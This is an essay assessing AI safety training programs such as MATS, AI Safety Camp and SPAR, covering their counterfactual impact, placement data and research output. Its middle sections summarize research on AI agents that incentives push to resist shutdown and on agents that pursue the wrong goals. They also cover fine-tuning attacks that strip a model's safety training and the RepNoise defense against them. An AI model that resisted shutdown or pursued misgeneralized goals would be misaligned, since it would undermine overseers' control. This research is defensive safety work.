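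The programs' effect also depends on what people would have done with no program at all. At the start of its winter 2023–24 round, MATS asked participants how they would otherwise have spent the winter. Twenty-four percent would most likely have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13 percent with one, so more than a third expected to do this kind of research anyway. Asking at the start is useful because success or gratitude can't yet influence the answers, and AISC and SPAR could add the question to their application forms with almost no effort.

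### What a high placement rate can prove

BlueDot, which has an AISC alumnus among its founders, tracked the 342 people it admitted to its 2022 alignment course, which consisted largely of readings and discussions. When they were accepted, 18 were working on AI safety. By 2024, 123 of the 342, or 36 percent, were working on it roughly full-time. That rate is much higher than the one from AISC's list, and the course cost £440 a student. The difference is probably due to the course attracting people who were already heading for the field, and to BlueDot looking for its former students more thoroughly than AISC did, rather than to reading about alignment being better training than doing research.

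BlueDot's breakdown supports this. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. Those 20 are about 6 percent of the people admitted, which is within Arb's range for AISC. The course cost about £1,400 per additional person if it gets credit for all 105, or about £7,500 if it gets credit only for the 20.

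Even the 20 are uncertain, because ChatGPT came out in the meantime and got many people interested in AI. BlueDot turned down about 108 of 450 applications. Looking up those applicants too would have given some idea of how many people entered the field without the course, although they were presumably weaker on average.

MATS's 2025 alumni survey reports much higher rates but is less informative. In the cohorts it tabulates, between 83 and 100 percent of respondents worked at AI safety organizations, though the accompanying summary gives the share as 50 to 80 percent or more. The table also lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort as working at frontier AI companies and 94 percent of them as working at safety organizations, so the categories must overlap or contain errors.

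Only 123 alumni replied. Ten of the alumni in the table last attended the winter 2023–24 round, which had 63 participants. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

The survey is more useful on how a program might help. Thirty-two respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills benefit the whole field, but a better résumé or reference does so only if the employer would otherwise have hired someone worse or left the job empty. It may instead just get a MATS graduate a job that an equally good candidate would have taken, which would still be counted as a success in a placement rate.

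### A study that could separate selection from effect

Looking up narrowly rejected applicants works best if a score decides who is admitted. People just above and just below the cutoff should then be nearly identical, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the program.

MATS already has such a cut. For its summer 2026 round, about 2,200 people applied, and language models graded those who passed an initial screening. For empirical research, research skills made up half the score, technical execution 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. The top 600 or so advanced, and mentors then chose about 120 of them.

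Unfortunately, this cut comes too early. Someone ranked 590th was allowed to continue but was unlikely to get a place. To correct for this, one would divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in admission rates:

effect of the program = difference in later careers ÷ difference in share admitted

If 5 percent of the people just above the cut got in, and MATS raised their chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points, they would differ from the people just below the cut by only one percentage point, which a study of a few hundred people could not detect. A better comparison would be between the last applicants to receive offers and the first on the waitlist, since mentors already rank them.

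AISC's research leads and SPAR's mentors could rank their applicants in the same way. Better still, they could name several applicants they would be equally happy to take and choose among them by lottery. If 10 percent of such people would enter the field without the program and the program raised that to 18 percent, a study would need roughly 290 people admitted and as many turned away to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. SPAR expects to accept more than 500 mentees in its latest round, so it might manage this in a round or two, while AISC would probably need several years. Much of the follow-up data could come from Talent Commons, a database Kairos is building to share information about program participants and job applicants who consent.

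Some of the rejected applicants would join other programs, so the study would measure SPAR's advantage over whatever else was available. A donor to SPAR should want to know this, but a small difference would not mean that such programs are useless. The study would also provide little evidence about the strongest applicants, who are far above the cutoff. If a few exceptional people account for most of the value, detailed accounts like Bushnaq's may still be the best evidence about them.

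## Can remote projects with little mentoring train researchers who contribute?

AISC and SPAR have both produced research that others in the field have used. In the clearest cases, though, the teams had help from experienced people at some point.

### Three research projects

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an AI system staying competent in a new situation but pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers used rewards to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in a random place, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of the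 training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Other agents failed in similar ways. One that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Another got rewards only for opening chests but went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

Camp participants did the central work. Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco each had the idea independently, Lee Sharkey thought of the CoinRun demonstration, and the three of them trained the agent with Jacob Pfau. They thank AISC for bringing them together and for part of their funding, but they also thank two established researchers, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, for guidance throughout. David Krueger of Cambridge joined after the first preprint, proposed the formal definition and one experiment, and did much of the writing. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2022. AISC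 deserves credit for forming the team and for its first results, but less for the published version.

Later research has continued to use the concept. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites the paper when it defines goal misgeneralization, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a method for preventing it. The method concentrates training on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. It worked better than training on randomly varied levels, though not perfectly.

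*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) presents RepNoise, a defense against attacks that undo a language model's safety training. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can carry out such an attack by training the model on harmful examples. Applied before the model's release, RepNoise preserves its performance on harmless text but makes it worse at predicting harmful text. It also pushes the model's internal activity on such text toward random noise, so that an attacker has less to recover.

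In one of the strongest attacks tested, training on 10,000 harmful examples raised an undefended model's harmfulness score from 0.05 to 0.73. With RepNoise, the score reached only 0.12, and the model could still learn harmless tasks. But attackers could still succeed by tuning their training more carefully or by using harmful questions from a different dataset. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats RepNoise as a shift from keeping outputs safe to removing the underlying harmful information.

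AISC's part in this work is harder to establish. Remmelt and colleagues list the paper among the camp's publications, but the camp doesn't appear in its acknowledgments. One co-author, Frank Rudzicz, holds a Canada CIFAR Chair in AI, so the team was not all beginners.

SPAR's example concerns AI agents that don't resist being shut down. An agent can often achieve more by running for longer, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. Elliott Thornley of MIT proposed training agents to prefer one course of action over another only when both last equally long. Such an agent would do as well as it could in the time it had, but wouldn't give up anything to get more time.

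Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested this on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. Pressing a button delays shutdown and may bring a more valuable coin within reach. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering earlier runs, and its reward for a coin is:

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m)

Here c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose. The current run is number i, a is the number of earlier runs of that length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first two runs were long. In the third run, collecting everything available earns 0.9 if the run is long and about 1.11 if it is short. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length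 at random and then collecting as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues proved that any agent that maximizes this reward does both.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks. In 200 test grids, agents collected about three-quarters of the value available for the run length they chose, 11 to 18 percent more than agents with an ordinary reward. They scored 0.75 to 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means an agent picks each of two lengths half the time. An agent can score 0.75 by choosing one length 79 percent of the time, so many of these agents probably still favored one length. A language model scored higher, with 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality, but it only had to pick from five written options. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the grid results as near-optimal, which overstates the results in grids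 the agents had not seen. The prediction that more advanced agents of this kind would accept shutdown still rests on theory.

The first paper came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and the website of ICLR, a leading conference, lists *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. SPAR's website quotes a mentee named Harry who worked on a project on training shutdownable agents. He is probably Harry Garland, the second author of the follow-up. It is less clear whether the first paper also came from SPAR. Thornley had already worked out much of the theory, so the newcomers could start with a well-defined experiment. Louis Thomson, a co-author of both papers, later took part in MATS.

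### How many projects lead to papers?

Three good papers are little evidence about a typical project. SPAR tells applicants that most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints co-authored by mentees. This is a lower bar than publication, because preprints don't have to pass peer review. SPAR's website shows selected research, including work accepted at ICML and NeurIPS, but not what every project produced. SPAR offered more than 250 projects across its spring 2025, fall 2025 and spring 2026 rounds. If all of them went ahead, "most" would mean roughly 130 papers. That is possible, but SPAR hasn't published enough information to check it.

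AISC's rate is much lower. In January 2024, the organizers listed eight papers from the 74 teams in the first eight editions. Even if the list was incomplete, most teams probably didn't publish a paper. Other projects end in a forum post, a tool or a campaign. One team in *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* gave language models toy worlds with randomized scientific laws and found that leading models could form and test hypotheses about them, though not reliably.

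### The case against AISC

The debate over whether AISC was worth saving took place mostly in the comments on Remmelt and Linsefors's appeal for donations. Thomas Kwa thought there was more than a 30 percent chance that funders had a good reason to turn the camp down. MATS had become more prestigious, and some people went directly to residencies at AI companies, so he expected AISC to miss the best applicants. He also suspected that the camp used experienced researchers' time inefficiently.

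Kwa then looked at the papers. Only two of the eight dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a conference workshop. Lucius Bushnaq, the alumnus at Apollo Research, replied that with so few papers, the rate had hardly dropped. He seems right, since two papers in two years is not clearly different from six in four. *Representation Noising* also came out four months after this exchange. But the low total is still a fair criticism if the camp's purpose is to produce papers.

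When Oliver Habryka assessed the camp for the LTFF, he mostly looked at the research leads and their teams, and gave them extra weight because the camp was going to depend on its leads more than before. Almost none of the leads or research directions excited him. He considered funding only the teams that did, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant.

Habryka thought this was the 2023 camp. If so, it was edition 8, which produced the policy project that later raised $594,000, more than any other project on the organizers' list. This suggests that an evaluator can't easily predict which projects will succeed, and that rejecting a whole camp because most of its projects look weak can be a mistake if a few account for most of the value. It doesn't refute Habryka, because one success is compatible with the projects being weak overall.

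Bushnaq also looked briefly at the edition 9 projects and thought they were no worse than those in his own camp. This surprised him, since established mentors had proposed the projects in his year. His own career is weaker evidence for the current format than it first appears, because he started at a camp with more experienced mentors.

Kwa also questioned Remmelt Ellen's judgment for promoting another writer's arguments that AI can't be controlled, which Kwa considered almost certainly unsound. Peter Barnett, who attended in 2021, thought the camp was probably good overall but worried that its advocacy projects would make people in AI safety look careless or uninformed. He wanted the campaigners to study their subject first. Ellen admitted that he had shared some of the writing too early, but defended the projects as carefully scoped. Linsefors pointed out that she chose most of the camp's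 projects independently of him. That was a good answer at the time, but she has since stepped back from organizing, so the answer now depends on Robert Kralisch's judgment.

### Whom do selective programs miss?

Linsefors agreed that AISC's participants are less talented on average than those at MATS. She thought this would make the camp pointless only if the very best people were all that mattered and selective programs never rejected any of them. She suspected that other people matter too, and she was certain that selective programs reject some of the best. Some people attend AISC and later get into MATS, which she took as proof that the camp helps people whom MATS doesn't yet recognize.

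These people might have got into MATS anyway, so this isn't quite proof. But her point about selection is sound. A program that accepts few of its applicants based on forms, tests and interviews will turn away some who would have done well, and a cheap program can afford to give them a chance.

People can also join AI Safety Camp without giving up a degree or job. Marius Hobbhahn, who attended in 2021–22 and later co-founded Apollo Research, found the camp less useful than MATS but thought it served people who were still deciding, and he guessed it was about 50 times cheaper. Another participant learned from the camp that policy research was the wrong choice, but their research partner became a professional researcher. One participant told Linsefors that the time would have been better spent learning other things. Bushnaq gave the camp €5,000, which is better evidence of its value than a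 testimonial but is still one person's view.

### Are papers the right measure?

Both organizers argued that Kwa was judging a training program by the wrong output. The list left out papers that alumni wrote later, and Linsefors thought most of the camp's value lay in the skills people gained. Ellen said the organizers didn't push teams to publish in selective venues, and that much important AI safety research had first appeared without peer review. Kwa replied that peer review at least checks that work is new, clear and reasonably good, and that conferences let newcomers meet experienced researchers.

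Ellen said he would worry if papers, grants and jobs all declined in later editions relative to the size of those editions. The camp passes this test on grants, since projects from editions 7 to 9 account for about two-thirds of the $1.4 million that AISC projects had raised by December 2024. But two projects received nearly all of that share, so it isn't evidence about the average team.

Kwa also examined in detail a project on "soft optimization", or getting an AI to pursue a goal without pushing it to extremes. He estimated that it had taken 24 person-weeks, assuming four people worked half-time for 12 weeks. He thought the result was slightly worse than a post of his own that had taken nine person-weeks. A team member replied that they had personally worked only about 10 hours a week, so the total was more like 12 to 15 person-weeks. If all four worked at that pace for 12 weeks, they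 put in 480 hours, or 12 full-time weeks, so the lower figure is plausible.

Kwa estimated that the team needed 2.7 times as much work as he did. The team member estimated 1.3 to 1.7 times as much, and the team spent many of those hours learning the subject. This is a respectable result for beginners. The team member also found it hard to do research part-time, which a count of hours doesn't capture. A fair comparison would use hours instead of calendar months and include what the team members could do afterwards.

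### Can a written plan replace a mentor?

Linsefors accepted that pairing inexperienced leads with inexperienced teams could go badly. She said AISC tries to prevent this by requiring each lead to write a plan first, which also lets participants judge the project before they join. She thinks planning and running one project is much easier than giving the general advice expected of a mentor, and that the leads' own work on the project largely makes up for their inexperience.

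An independent researcher's 2022 interviews with AISC participants and mentors partly support this. Teams mostly chose their own projects then, and participants got surprisingly little from their mentors unless the mentors put in a lot of time, which most did not. Mentors usually gave occasional advice and proofread the final report. The interviewer attributed about 35 percent of the camp's value to participants testing whether research suited them, 30 percent to participants showing others what they could do, and only 15 percent to the research itself. A lead who works with the team every week may well be more useful than a distant expert, but the interviews don't show that a lead can replace an expert who is closely involved, as Shah and Hubinger seem to have been with the goal misgeneralization team.

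A plan also can't correct a project that goes wrong halfway through. The Berkeley students who ran SPAR in spring 2023 spent little time overseeing projects during the semester, so even with researchers as mentors, they couldn't easily tell which projects were going wrong. They had begun planning only a month ahead, one organizer did most of the work, and without funding they couldn't promptly reimburse teams for computing. Most of the 38 people they admitted, out of 96 applicants, already had good machine learning experience, so a lack of talent was probably not the main difficulty.

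SPAR now requires regular written reports from mentees and offers projects up to $30,000 for research expenses. It looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS participant. Junior graduate students and MATS participants can propose only projects close to their existing research. These policies address the Berkeley students' problems fairly directly. AISC could require similar reports at little cost, but its two or three organizers would have little time to read them for about 30 projects.

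### What is the field short of?

The value of this training depends on what the field lacks. In his comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, Kidd said that AI safety is short of research leads, while many competent software engineers are entering the field. If he is right, the research leads may be AISC's most important trainees, even though team members far outnumber them. Linsefors said that several leads had told her the experience helped them develop. AISC gives practice leading projects to people SPAR would often consider too inexperienced to mentor.

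It is still unclear how good the practice is. Someone who leads a weak project without expert feedback may learn how to organize a team but not how to choose a better question. The MATS alumni who credit AISC and SPAR with helping them become research leads also had MATS training, possibly before they led a project.

By December 2024, AISC's organizers had told donors that they thought the main bottlenecks had shifted to money for salaries and the management of organizations. They still argued for keeping the camp going because governments and other institutions might soon create many more jobs, and restarting a program costs more than maintaining it. Kidd had reported early that year that 85 percent of the MATS participants who sought funding to continue their research got it. AISC's participants are usually less experienced, so a shortage of salaries is likely to hurt them first.

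AI agents could also reduce the demand for beginners. At MATS, Thomson built Prism, a system of AI agents that investigates whether tests of AI models measure what they are supposed to. It found a flaw in the scoring of a test for harmful behavior by AI agents. A SPAR or AISC team might once have spent three months on such an investigation. If agents take over more of this work, mentors will have less reason to give newcomers time in return for help, and SPAR depends on that exchange. Practice in choosing questions and checking answers would become more valuable, and AISC's leads already get some of it.
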